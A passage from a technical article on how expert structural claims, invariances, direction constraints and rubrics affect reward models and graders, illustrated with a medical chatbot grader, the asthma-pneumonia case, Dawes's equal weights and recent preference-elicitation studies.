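The first term is the usual preference loss. $\mathcal L_{\text{info}}$ limits how much information each part can hold, and $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two parts together to reproduce $h$. The last term uses a second predictor, which predicts the preferred answer from $z^{nc}$ alone. The minus sign means training changes the representation to make this predictor fail.

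On mathematics problems, the researchers grouped preferred answers by length and compared the groups' average rewards. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of 0.03, while those of the other reward models varied much more and tended to be lower for long answers. But the groups contained different answers, not longer and shorter versions of the same ones. If the long answers were worse on average, giving every group about the same average reward would be a mistake.

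To test for flattery, the researchers added a fixed opening phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both, so it no longer indicated which answer was better. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than when trained on unaltered data, and CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate. On test sets from other sources, the drops were 5.8 and 1.1 points. This is good evidence that CausalRM is not easily misled by a stock phrase, but the phrase doesn't flatter anyone or agree with a false belief.

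The loss doesn't clearly explain why CausalRM resists the phrase. The phrase helped to predict the winner in training, so the last term should push it out of $z^{nc}$, and the preference loss should favor encoding it in $z^c$. The limit on information may explain much of the resistance, since InfoRM, an earlier reward model with such a limit but no split, lost only 4.0 points. In any case, preferences alone can't separate the phrase from the quality it usually accompanied.

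One remedy is to ask people for a reason with each preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) trains a reward model on both, and reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions differ from those in training.

### From the patient's name to the patient's age

Suppose the hospital doesn't want its chatbot to give older patients worse answers. Someone proposes that a patient's age, like their name, should not affect the grade. The developer already has software that swaps names and can easily extend it to swap ages.

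Suppose a patient has a fever of 38.5°C, and the chatbot advises rest, fluids and seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. This is reasonable advice for a healthy 30-year-old, and the clinician gives it a 9. The clinician gives the same advice a 1 if the patient is a six-week-old baby, because a fever at that age needs urgent medical attention and the advice is dangerous.

If 95 of 100 graded examples concern adults and five concern babies, a grader that has to give both the same grade will minimize its squared error at

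$$0.95\times 9+0.05\times 1=8.6$$

The grader gives the dangerous advice 8.6 out of 10. The average squared error is about 3, and most of it comes from the five babies. Collecting more labels in the same proportions won't help, because the grader can't use the one fact that separates the two cases. The theorems about needing less data also don't apply, because the symmetry is false.

Augmentation leads to the same grade. If the software makes an adult version and a baby version of every example and copies the original grade to both, 95 of the baby versions get a 9 and only five get a 1. The clinician graded every real case correctly, but those 95 nines are false, and so are the five ones copied to adult versions.

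A consistency penalty does less damage when there are more labels to counteract it. With ten labels for each patient, one penalized pair and $\lambda$ at 10, the scores that minimize the total loss are about 6.3 for the adult and 3.7 for the baby. The gap is 2.7 points when it should be 8. With 100 labels for each patient, the gap is 6.7. If nobody has graded an answer about a baby, the penalty pulls the score for the baby's version all the way to the adult's 9.

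Other invariance claims can be too broad in the same way. The claim that formatting doesn't matter fails when the user asks for a table, and Crome's language model rightly counted format as part of quality in that case. A user's opinion is irrelevant to a sum, but a patient's belief that a rash is the same allergic reaction as last year may be useful evidence for the chatbot. Even Crome's neutral pairs could cause trouble in a medical grader. If neither answer addresses the question but one recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, the hospital would probably not want the grader to treat them as tied.

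An invariance test based on the broad claim about age would not catch the mistake. The grade stays at 8.6 when the baby's age is swapped for an adult's, so the test would pass. The clinician can narrow the claim by saying where it holds. For this fever question, changing a healthy adult's age from 30 to 40 should not change the grade, but changing it to six weeks should. The hospital's original concern also needs a separate claim, such as that an answer should be equally respectful and thorough at any age.

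## Finding and handling wrong claims

A wrong structural claim does damage wherever it applies, as the claim about age did for every question about a baby, and most graders will use several claims together. If ten claims are each 80% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only

$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$$

On average, two of the ten claims are wrong. Each claim would have to be about 99% likely to be right for there to be a 90% chance that all ten are. Shared errors raise the chance that all ten are right, but also the chance that many are wrong together.

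Mistakes in labels partly cancel if clinicians grade too high about as often as too low, and collecting more labels helps. More labels can't correct a wrong claim that is imposed on the model as a constraint. If the claim gives a factor's effect the wrong sign, the best fit the constraint allows is to give the factor no effect. Suppose half the answers contain a factor that lowers the grade by $\delta$ points. Ignoring it adds $\delta^2/4$ to the average squared error, which is 0.25 for a one-point effect and 4 for a four-point effect. The most harmful mistakes are therefore also the easiest to find, because they increase the error most.

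### Checking claims against data

The analyst can start by fitting the model with and without a claim and comparing the errors on held-out examples, which neither fit used. Training error doesn't help identify a wrong claim, because a constrained model can never fit the training data better than an unconstrained one. In a simulation with ten training examples, Daee and colleagues found that the training error rose as a simulated expert answered more questions, while the error on new data fell. With several claims, it's better to remove one at a time, because the improvement from nine good claims can hide the damage from a bad one.

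Next, the analyst can count the claims whose constraints are active. A constraint is active if the fit would break the claim without it. An inactive constraint isn't changing the result, so the active ones deserve attention, but small samples activate many constraints by chance. Suppose a warning really raises the grade by 1 point, grades vary with a standard deviation of 3, and the analyst has $n$ labelled answers with the warning and $n$ without. The chance that the constraint is active is

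$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{3\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

This is 23% for $n=10$ and 1% for $n=100$. With ten correct claims of this kind and ten labels on each side, two or three active constraints would be normal. Eight would suggest that something is wrong, but the analyst couldn't tell which claims were at fault.

The analyst can then test individual directions in the data. To detect that a factor lowers the grade by $\delta$ when the clinician said it never does, the number of labels needed on each side is roughly

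$$n\approx\frac{12.4\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the grades. This assumes that answers with and without the factor are otherwise alike. Under the all-else-equal reading, the analyst has to compare answers that match on the other factors, which leaves fewer usable labels.

Having a clinician grade the same answer before and after an edit takes far fewer labels, because nothing else about the answer changes. The table assumes the change in grade has a standard deviation of 1.5 across answers. For held-out error, it assumes the two versions of the model disagree on 10% of cases. Each figure gives an 80% chance of catching a real problem and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

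| Check | Problem to detect | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | The claim costs 5 points of accuracy | About 230 held-out cases |
| Held-out error | The claim costs 2 points of accuracy | About 1,500 held-out cases |
| Direction, using existing answers | The factor lowers the grade by 1 point | About 220 labels |
| Direction, using existing answers | The factor lowers the grade by 0.5 points | About 890 labels |
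| Direction, using edited pairs | The factor lowers the grade by 1 point | About 32 labels |
| Direction, using edited pairs | The factor lowers the grade by 0.5 points | About 115 labels |

These numbers are a problem because people use this method when data are scarce. Altendorf and colleagues saw the clearest gains from direction claims with fewer than ten examples, which is too few for any of these checks to work. By the time an analyst has 220 labels for a factor, the model can usually learn its direction without the claim. Edited pairs are the most practical solution for a grader, but they don't work for outcomes such as survival, because nobody can edit a patient's history and observe the result.

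Finally, the analyst can ask the respondent about any contradiction between a claim and the data. This needs no new labels, and it's the only one of these checks that can reveal why the two disagree.

### How far one contradiction should move the analyst

In the earlier isotonic regression example, five answers with one warning had an average grade of 6, and ten with two warnings averaged 3. Suppose the analyst was 80% sure that a second warning raises the grade. How sure should they be after seeing these labels?

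With a standard deviation of 3 points, the variance of the difference between the averages is $9(1/5+1/10)=2.7$. For simplicity, suppose the second warning either raises the grade by 1 point or lowers it by 1. A drop of 3 points is then more likely under the second possibility by a factor of

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{drop of 3}\mid \text{lowers by 1})}{\Pr(\text{drop of 3}\mid \text{raises by 1})}=\exp\!\left(\frac{(3+1)^2-(3-1)^2}{2\times 2.7}\right)\approx 9.2$$

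The analyst's initial odds were 4 to 1 in favour of the claim. Dividing by 9.2 gives odds of 0.43 to 1, so the probability that the claim is right falls from 80% to 30%.

The answer depends heavily on how large an effect the analyst considers plausible. If the second warning could only raise or lower the grade by 0.2 points, the same labels would be only 1.6 times as likely under the opposite sign, and the claim would still be 72% likely to be true. A big drop in a small sample is weak evidence about a small effect. The analyst should also be careful if they noticed this drop only because it was the worst of several comparisons.

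The calculation assumes that the labels and the clinician's claim are about the same question. When they aren't, even overwhelming data can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a case. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

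Another system in the project learned readable rules, and one was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls taking the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after thinking about it they said the pattern in the data was probably real.

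Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The records accurately showed the risk to asthmatics who received intensive treatment, but the hospital needed to know their risk without it to decide whom to treat. Using the learned rule to send asthmatics home would have removed the care that kept them alive.

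None of the statistical checks would have prevented this. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals and received the same kind of care, so a model constrained to the clinicians' sign would probably have predicted their deaths less accurately than an unconstrained one. The constraint would have been active, and a test of the direction would have counted against the clinicians' claim. More records of the same kind would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

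The researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatics. But nobody could read the networks to find out what similar patterns they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive care, in which case a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. The regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

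The worry about other patterns was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible readable model to records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Its AUC was 0.857, better than logistic regression's 0.843. It again learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and it learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, and recommended further investigation.

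A direction claim requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk would only partly have solved the problem. Because asthma is associated with lower risk in the data, the fitted effect would have been zero, and the model would have treated asthmatics like otherwise similar patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, asthmatics who stay out of hospital have a much higher risk. Predicting that risk correctly requires an estimate of the size of the effect, and the obvious way to get one, withholding care from asthmatics, would be unethical.

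### Taking a contradiction back to the respondent

The asthma records and the Haberman data contradicted equally plausible claims, but the clinicians were right about asthma and the researchers were wrong about breast cancer, so we can't tell from the conflict alone whether to believe the data or the experts. The model may also be wrong. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) compares a statistical model to a lens that can filter out relevant observations. If an expert's revised beliefs differ from the model's updated estimates, the expert may be perfectly coherent and the analyst may have chosen the wrong model.

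It therefore makes sense to ask the respondent how both the claim and the data could be true. In the asthma case, the doctors answered that asthmatics received intensive care. An explanation like this should have consequences the analyst can check, such as more intensive-care admissions among asthmatics. Otherwise, respondents can explain away any evidence they dislike. The self-declared experts in the Pakistani telephone study, for instance, resisted contrary evidence.

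### Counting the same data twice

Showing respondents a result can also lead the analyst to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the analyst tells a clinician that answers with two warnings received lower grades, and the clinician replies that a second warning probably distracts patients. If the analyst records this reply as a new claim that a second warning lowers the grade, the same 15 labels may count twice, once directly and once through the clinician. Applying the factor of 9.2 twice would cut the probability of the original claim from 80% to about 5%, when the labels justify only a fall to 30%.

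Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, tested how much this matters. They trained a model on 500 Amazon reviews of kitchen products to predict star ratings from the words in each review. They then asked 48 students and researchers to indicate with sliders how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant to the rating. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the model's estimates for the other. The researchers excluded three participants who had rushed or skipped most of the questions.

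The starting positions influenced the answers. The model gave "heavy" a 20% chance of being relevant. People who saw this estimate averaged 36%, while the others averaged 52%. Across all the words, answers correlated with the model's estimates at 0.46 in the group that saw them and 0.33 in the group that didn't.

To remove the echo, the researchers assumed that each participant had combined the displayed estimate with their own knowledge using Bayes' theorem. Dividing the odds in the answer by the displayed odds then leaves the participant's own contribution. For example, if the model shows 89% and a participant answers 90%, that contribution is

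$$\frac{0.90/0.10}{0.89/0.11}\approx 1.1$$

The participant has added almost no information, but a model that treats the 90% as independent evidence will multiply its own odds by 9 and become 98.6% confident.

| Information used | Average squared error on new reviews |
|---|---|
| Reviews only | 1.835 |
| Answers from people who didn't see the model's estimates | 1.749 |
| Answers from people who saw them, uncorrected | 1.744 |
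| Answers from people who saw them, corrected | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people who saw the estimates. Uncorrected answers were less useful because people echoed the estimates, but they still gave better predictions than no answers. The correction may have gone too far, since it reduced the answers' correlation with the model's estimates to about zero, while people who never saw the estimates agreed with them to some extent. The questions were about relevance, so the study doesn't show how strongly people echo estimates of direction.

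A simple precaution is to collect and save every claim before showing anyone the data. If a contradiction comes up later, the analyst can ask for reasons and outside evidence, and add a new claim only if it rests on something other than the labels the model already uses.

### When to use a soft constraint

If each of ten claims has an 80% chance of being right, imposing them all as hard constraints will very likely impose at least one mistake. Soft constraints are therefore the better default for factual claims, especially when there are several. They also let the analyst learn from respondents who are only moderately reliable. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (2023) models an expert who chooses among four possible causal relationships between two variables. The expert's answers are useful as long as they are right more than a quarter of the time, the rate expected from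 guessing.

Hard constraints make sense when a claim can't reasonably be false. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery of Mixtures* (Björkman, Loría and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a biomarker can't cause a patient's age. A hospital's decision about its own grading standard can also be a hard constraint, because labels that contradict it fail to follow the standard.

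For less certain claims, Björkman and colleagues convert an expert's stated probability $\psi$ that one variable causes another into a number of imagined observations. In one version of their formula, with an expert who starts out neutral, a probability above 50% counts as

$$n=\frac{2\psi-1}{1-\psi}$$

observations, rounded down. A probability of 80% counts as 3 observations, 90% as 8 and 99% as 98. A more firmly neutral starting point can double these numbers, so the analyst's settings matter as well as the expert's answer. In simulations, the method recovered causal graphs better with an expert who was right 90% of the time than without one. But the steep rise near certainty makes overconfidence costly, so accuracy on seed questions would be a safer input than stated confidence.

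Soft constraints protect against wrong claims but not against misleading data. In the pneumonia project, thousands of records would have outweighed a soft constraint on the effect of asthma, and the dangerous pattern would have returned. When the analyst knows that the data don't measure the relevant effect of a factor, it's better to remove the effect the model learned or set it by hand. Deleting the factor and retraining is less reliable, because the model may then attribute some of the factor's effect to related ones, such as wheezing.

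### Information that nobody stated

A correct claim can still mislead if the method adds information that the respondent never gave. Economists have argued about this for a decade in work on vector autoregressions, which predict several economic series from their past values. The prediction errors mix the effects of several causes, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. Many ways of separating the causes fit the data equally well, and each corresponds to a rotation of the same set of numbers. Economists often draw rotations at random and keep those that satisfy sign restrictions, which are direction claims such as "higher interest rates don't raise prices".

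However, treating all rotations as equally likely makes some effect sizes more likely than others. In the simplest case, with two uncorrelated series scaled to have the same variance, a cause's effect on one series is $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle of rotation. If every angle is equally likely, there is a 29% chance that the size of the effect is above 0.9, compared with 10% if all sizes from 0 to 1 were equally likely. Keeping only positive effects leaves both percentages unchanged. An economist who specifies only that the effect is positive therefore also builds into the model a substantial chance that it is close to the maximum.

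Baumeister and Hamilton (2015) raised this kind of concern in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information*. In 2018, they demonstrated it with a model of output, inflation and interest rates. They kept every random rotation, without imposing any sign restrictions, and the results still appeared to show that output was more likely to rise than fall after an increase in interest rates. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) avoids sign restrictions because of this work.

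In *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses* (2025), Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner challenged the call for caution. In *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions* (2026), they offered a different explanation of the 2018 result. They point out that Baumeister and Hamilton had scaled every result so that interest rates rose by 0.25 percentage points, which is itself a sign restriction, and that the unexpected movements in interest rates and output were positively correlated. When Arias and colleagues set that correlation to zero, the apparent effect on output disappeared. They therefore attribute the effect to the hidden restriction rather than the random rotations. On either explanation, the result depended on an assumption that the researchers hadn't meant to make.

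Inoue and Kilian (2025), in *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, recommend simulating what the assumptions imply before using any data, and publishing the result. None of the priors in their examples was clearly unreasonable, but they advise caution when the restrictions leave a wide range of possible effects and the implied prior conflicts with the researcher's beliefs. A wrong restriction won't necessarily make the fit fail. As *Beyond Validity* (2026) notes, wrong signs can leave a set of possible answers that excludes the true one.

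The same simulation is easy to run for a medical grader. Suppose the grade is a weighted sum of ten yes-or-no factors, and each weight starts with a bell-curve prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The claim that a factor raises the grade removes the negative half of the curve, leaving an average weight of about 0.8. With ten such claims, an answer that has all ten factors will score about 8 points higher, on average, than an answer with none, before the analyst uses any labels. The clinicians said only that each factor raises the grade, not how large this gap should be. If they expect a gap of about 2 points, the analyst can reduce each standard deviation to 0.25.

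## Structural claims against labels and preferences at equal human effort

In the grader with ten yes-or-no factors, each factor can raise or lower the grade, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible patterns of signs. Ten correct direction claims, one for each factor, leave only one pattern. The analyst still has to estimate the sizes of the effects from labels or guess them.

### What ten signs are worth

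The simplest guess is that every factor has the same weight. Suppose each factor appears in half the answers, independently of the others. If the correct grade has weights $w_j$ and the grader uses weights $v_j$, the correlation between their grades is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j v_j w_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

If the true weights are in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the largest effect is ten times the smallest, but equal weights with the right signs still give a correlation of 0.89.

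Now suppose the clinician grades answers instead. The grades scatter around the correct ones with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a typical effect (the root mean square of the ten) is 1 point. If the analyst chooses the answers well, a linear model fitted to $N$ labels has a correlation of roughly

$$r\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+16/N}}$$

It takes about 58 labels to reach 0.89.

A fair comparison also has to count the clinician's time. Say that grading an answer takes two minutes and that answering a carefully worded question about direction takes five. The clinician can then spend 50 minutes on 25 labels or on ten claims:

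| What the clinician provides in 50 minutes | Correlation with the correct grade |
|---|---|
| 25 labels | 0.78 |
| Ten claims, all right | 0.89 |
| Ten claims, one wrong | 0.71 on average |
| Ten claims, two wrong | 0.53 on average |

The times are guesses, and claims would compare better with labels if people could state them faster. But in this example, one wrong sign in ten is enough to make labels the better use of people's time, and people who are right 80% of the time get two in ten wrong on average.

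Equal weights also do badly when one factor dominates. If missing an emergency matters ten times as much as each of the other nine factors, ten correct signs give a correlation of only 0.58, well below the correlation from the 25 labels. If the clinician adds a single ordering claim, that a missed emergency matters at least as much as the other nine factors together, the analyst can give it nine times the weight of each other factor, and the correlation rises above 0.99.

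### Dawes's equal weights

Psychologists have made a similar comparison with real people. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) collected studies in which people predicted an outcome case by case from several numerical measures. In one, clinical psychologists used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. In others, people predicted how well graduate students would do.

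Dawes compared these predictions with a very simple model. It put the measures on a common scale and added them up with equal weights, and the only expert knowledge in it was the choice of measures and the sign of each. The table gives correlations with the actual outcome:

| Outcome | Judges' own predictions | Linear model fitted to the judges' predictions | Equal weights with chosen signs | Linear model fitted to real outcomes, tested on new cases |
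|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The model fitted to the judges' predictions is the closest here to a model trained on human labels. It outperformed the judges because it applied their policy more consistently than they did. A model with equal weights outperformed it in every row, and it only required someone to choose the signs of the weights once, while each judge had to work through a long list of cases.

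A model fitted to the real outcomes of 861 psychiatric patients clearly beat equal weights. About 90 Illinois students were too few to estimate ten weights well, and equal weights did slightly better.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which measures matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them for a particular case. That supports asking people for signs, but the conditions were favourable, since it takes little expertise to guess that better test scores go with better grades. Scoring by correlation also favoured equal weights, because it ignores the absolute level of the predictions, which equal weights don't provide.

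### Labelling words and explaining labels

In *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) asked people to pick out words that would help a program sort documents by topic. People found more than half of the most relevant words, and judging a word took them about a fifth as long as labelling a document.

Marking a word as evidence for a topic is a direction claim. For instance, "puck" raises the probability that an article is about hockey. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features Using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, turned such claims into a training signal for a classifier. For each word $k$, the analyst sets a rough target $\tilde p_k$, such as 90% hockey. The loss then penalizes the distance between the target and the classifier's average prediction over the set $U_k$ of unlabelled documents that contain the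 word:

$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\tilde p_k\ \Big\|\ \frac{1}{|U_k|}\sum_{x\in U_k}p_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because the penalty applies to an average, the classifier can still assign a particular article about pucks to a different class.

In their comparison, a classifier that sorted messages about IBM computers from messages about Macs was right 80% of the time after one minute of labelling words, and 77% of the time after ten minutes of labelling documents. Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009), in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, then had the program choose which features people should label. On two tasks that involved tagging the parts of a text, this worked better than labelling features the program hadn't chosen, and better than having the program choose whole examples to label.

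Hancock and colleagues (2018) asked people to give a reason with each label in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*. Someone deciding whether a sentence describes two people as married might say yes "because the words 'his wife' are right before person 2". A program turned these reasons into rules, used the rules to label many more sentences, and trained a classifier on the resulting noisy labels. On three such tasks, people could train a classifier to comparable accuracy 5 to 100 times faster by giving explanations than by giving labels alone.

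These are the clearest wins for claims at equal effort, but the gap would probably be much smaller today. The classifiers started with no knowledge of language, so a person could teach them a lot by pointing out one word, whereas a modern language model already associates pucks with hockey. The tasks also suited claims unusually well, since single words or phrases were enough to identify the right label, and the researchers had plenty of unlabelled text to apply the claims to.

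### Asking why somebody prefers an output

A comparison doesn't record why the person preferred one option. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked for the reason as well. They showed people two simulated drives by a self-driving car and asked which was better. They then asked which of seven features, including speed and distance from other cars, was most responsible for the preference.

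If $\theta_f$ is the weight a person gives feature $f$, and $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two drives on that feature, the model assumes

$$P(\text{person names } f)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Delta_f|\big)}{\sum_i\exp\!\big(\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Delta_i|\big)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people answer. The answer ranks the features by their contribution to one comparison, so it lies somewhere between a preference and an ordering claim.

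The earlier example of the warning, the length and the patient's name shows how much naming a feature can add to a preference. Three versions of the reward model fitted the clinician's preference equally well, with contributions from those features, in that order, of 2, 0 and 0; of 0, 2 and 0; or of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With $\beta$ at 1, a clinician would name the warning with probability 0.79 under the first version, 0.11 under the second and 0.27 under the third. If all three were equally likely beforehand, the answer "the warning" raises the probability of the first from 33% to 67%.

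In the user study, ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with an added feature question. Basu and colleagues trained a car on each set and showed the students both cars in ten new road scenes. The students chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time.

The study gave both methods the same number of queries, but a query with a feature question takes more work because it asks for two answers. A stricter test would have given the plain method more comparisons. But the students said that the feature questions helped them compare the drives, and in a pilot their comparisons were much more consistent when paired with feature questions. The program may have caused some of this improvement by choosing pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge.

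In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ask about interactions in the same concrete way. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but hardly matters when it is cold. Their method shows a person two scenes and asks in which one the robot keeps a better distance from the stove, or whether they are equal. Two scenes with a cold stove count as equal, however close the robot gets. With simulated people, the method needed a tenth as many preference queries as earlier methods to learn an equally accurate reward.

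That figure leaves out the questions about context. Each method first trained on 100 queries, which asked about context in the new method and about overall preferences in the others. The saving is therefore largest when several users or tasks can share the answers about context. Twelve people also taught a robot their own preferences this way. This is encouraging, because the social scientists in Li and colleagues' study predicted interactions badly when asked about them in the abstract.

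### Editing a model's inferences

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) is the largest recent test of stated preferences. Its participants could correct the conclusions that a model drew from their choices. There were two studies, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, with about 450 people in each. Each person chose 20 times between two options, such as two films.

The method begins before any participant arrives:

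1. The researchers sample 100 pairs of options, and a language model lists reasons why someone might choose each one.
2. The language model condenses the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy and moral integrity for the dilemmas, or humour and action for the films.
3. It compares many pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores.
4. A regression finds the direction that best matches those scores in a 4,096-number representation of each option.

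The preference model then uses only these ten directions. After a choice, the program can show the participant three conclusions, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". Each is a direction claim with a rough size. In one version of the task, participants could keep or remove each conclusion. In another, they could change it on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

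The program averages these answers into a vector $\bar\theta$ and uses it as a soft constraint. If $u_t$ holds the differences between the chosen and rejected options on the ten dimensions, the fitted preferences $\theta$ minimize

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{20}\log\sigma\big(u_t^{\top}\theta\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards what the person said, with strength $\mu$. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the others.

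| What the method adds | Compared with | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dimensions from the language model | Ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keeping or removing conclusions | The ten dimensions without edits | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (no reliable effect) |
| Changing conclusions on a five-level scale | The ten dimensions without edits | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

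With 20 choices per person, 4.5 points is about one more correct prediction per participant. The edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and their advantage shrank as it got more. Altendorf and colleagues saw a similar pattern with direction claims and small training sets.

The gains from editing also depended on $\mu$. The table uses values the researchers chose on some participants and tested on others. With the values the program used during the sessions, the gains fell to 1.8 and 1.1 points on the dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 on the films, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically reliable. A developer would need a pilot study to find a good value of $\mu$ before relying on the edits.

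Wojtowicz and colleagues did not equalize time. Their baseline uses the same 20 choices without the edits, so the comparison leaves out the time participants spent checking up to 60 conclusions. The median session lasted about 14 minutes for the dilemmas and 10 for the films, but these figures combine all versions of the task. If checking three conclusions takes as long as making one choice, a fair baseline would have had 40 choices. The baseline's accuracy was still rising with each extra choice, so it might well have caught up with the method.

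The edits may also repeat information from the person's choices. The program derives each suggested conclusion from the option the person has just chosen. If the person leaves the suggestion unchanged, $\bar\theta$ moves in the direction of that choice, and the model partly counts the choice twice. Daee and colleagues had to correct for the same kind of double counting in their study of Amazon reviews.

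The largest gains in the table required no extra work from the participants, because a language model proposed the dimensions. But random directions are a weak baseline. The researchers also tried the ten directions along which the options vary most, which a standard statistical method finds without a language model. The named dimensions beat these on the dilemmas but only matched them on the films.

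For films, participants clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that took account of which conclusions they had kept or removed, but it did not predict their choices any more accurately. Approval of a summary is therefore a poor test of whether its claims have helped. A hospital that shows clinicians a list of what its grader has learned should still test the grader on new answers.

### Rubrics as bundles of claims

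The direction claims in a rubric suit reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps writing new answers that each need a score. The same criterion can be used to score every answer the model writes to a question, whereas a clinician's grade applies to only one answer.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared human-written rubrics with rubrics written by a language model, o3-mini. They also had o3-mini score each answer directly, without a rubric. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with each kind of reward. The win rates in the table are the percentages of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer.

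| Test | Direct scores | Synthetic rubrics | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, win rate | 51.3 | 52.8 | 62.2 |
| Expert science and maths questions, win rate | 44.0 | 46.4 | 51.8 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions), win rate | 42.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests), win rate | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), accuracy | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
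| GSM8K (school maths), accuracy | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Human-written rubrics did better than synthetic ones on seven of nine measures. The gains were large on open-ended questions and tiny on questions with right or wrong answers. Human-written rubrics also beat direct scores on every measure.

However, people wrote 49,082 criteria for 3,364 training questions, an average of about 15 per question, and the other two methods needed none of this work. The study also didn't include a reward model trained on human grades or preferences that took as long to collect as the criteria. The results show that people's claims contained something a language model's claims did not, but they can't show that writing criteria was the best use of people's time.

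A rubric also misses whatever its writers leave out. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that meets it but adds an irrelevant fact about acids still gets full marks. They prove that the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. If the listed criteria carry 20 points, this limit is much lower when the missing ones carry 2 than when they carry 15.

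Comparing answers can help find the missing criteria. During training, o3-mini compared pairs of answers, one from the current model and one from an earlier version, and wrote new criteria based on the differences. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4 to as much as 55.0, while having o3-mini look at one answer at a time raised it only to 48.1. The researchers didn't try this with people, but it seems sensible to show clinicians two answers side by side when asking what a rubric should cover.

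### General claims that fail on close calls

Writing 15 criteria for every question is slow, so developers would like one rubric that works for all questions. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on long research reports. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with at least three experts judging each pair. The researchers then checked how often various rubrics gave a higher score to the report that most experts preferred.

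| Method | Agreement with the experts' majority on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| General rubric that people had written | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing a report without a rubric | 59.9% |
| Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each query | 60.8% |
| Rubrics for each query from a smaller model trained on the experts' preferences | 65.7% |

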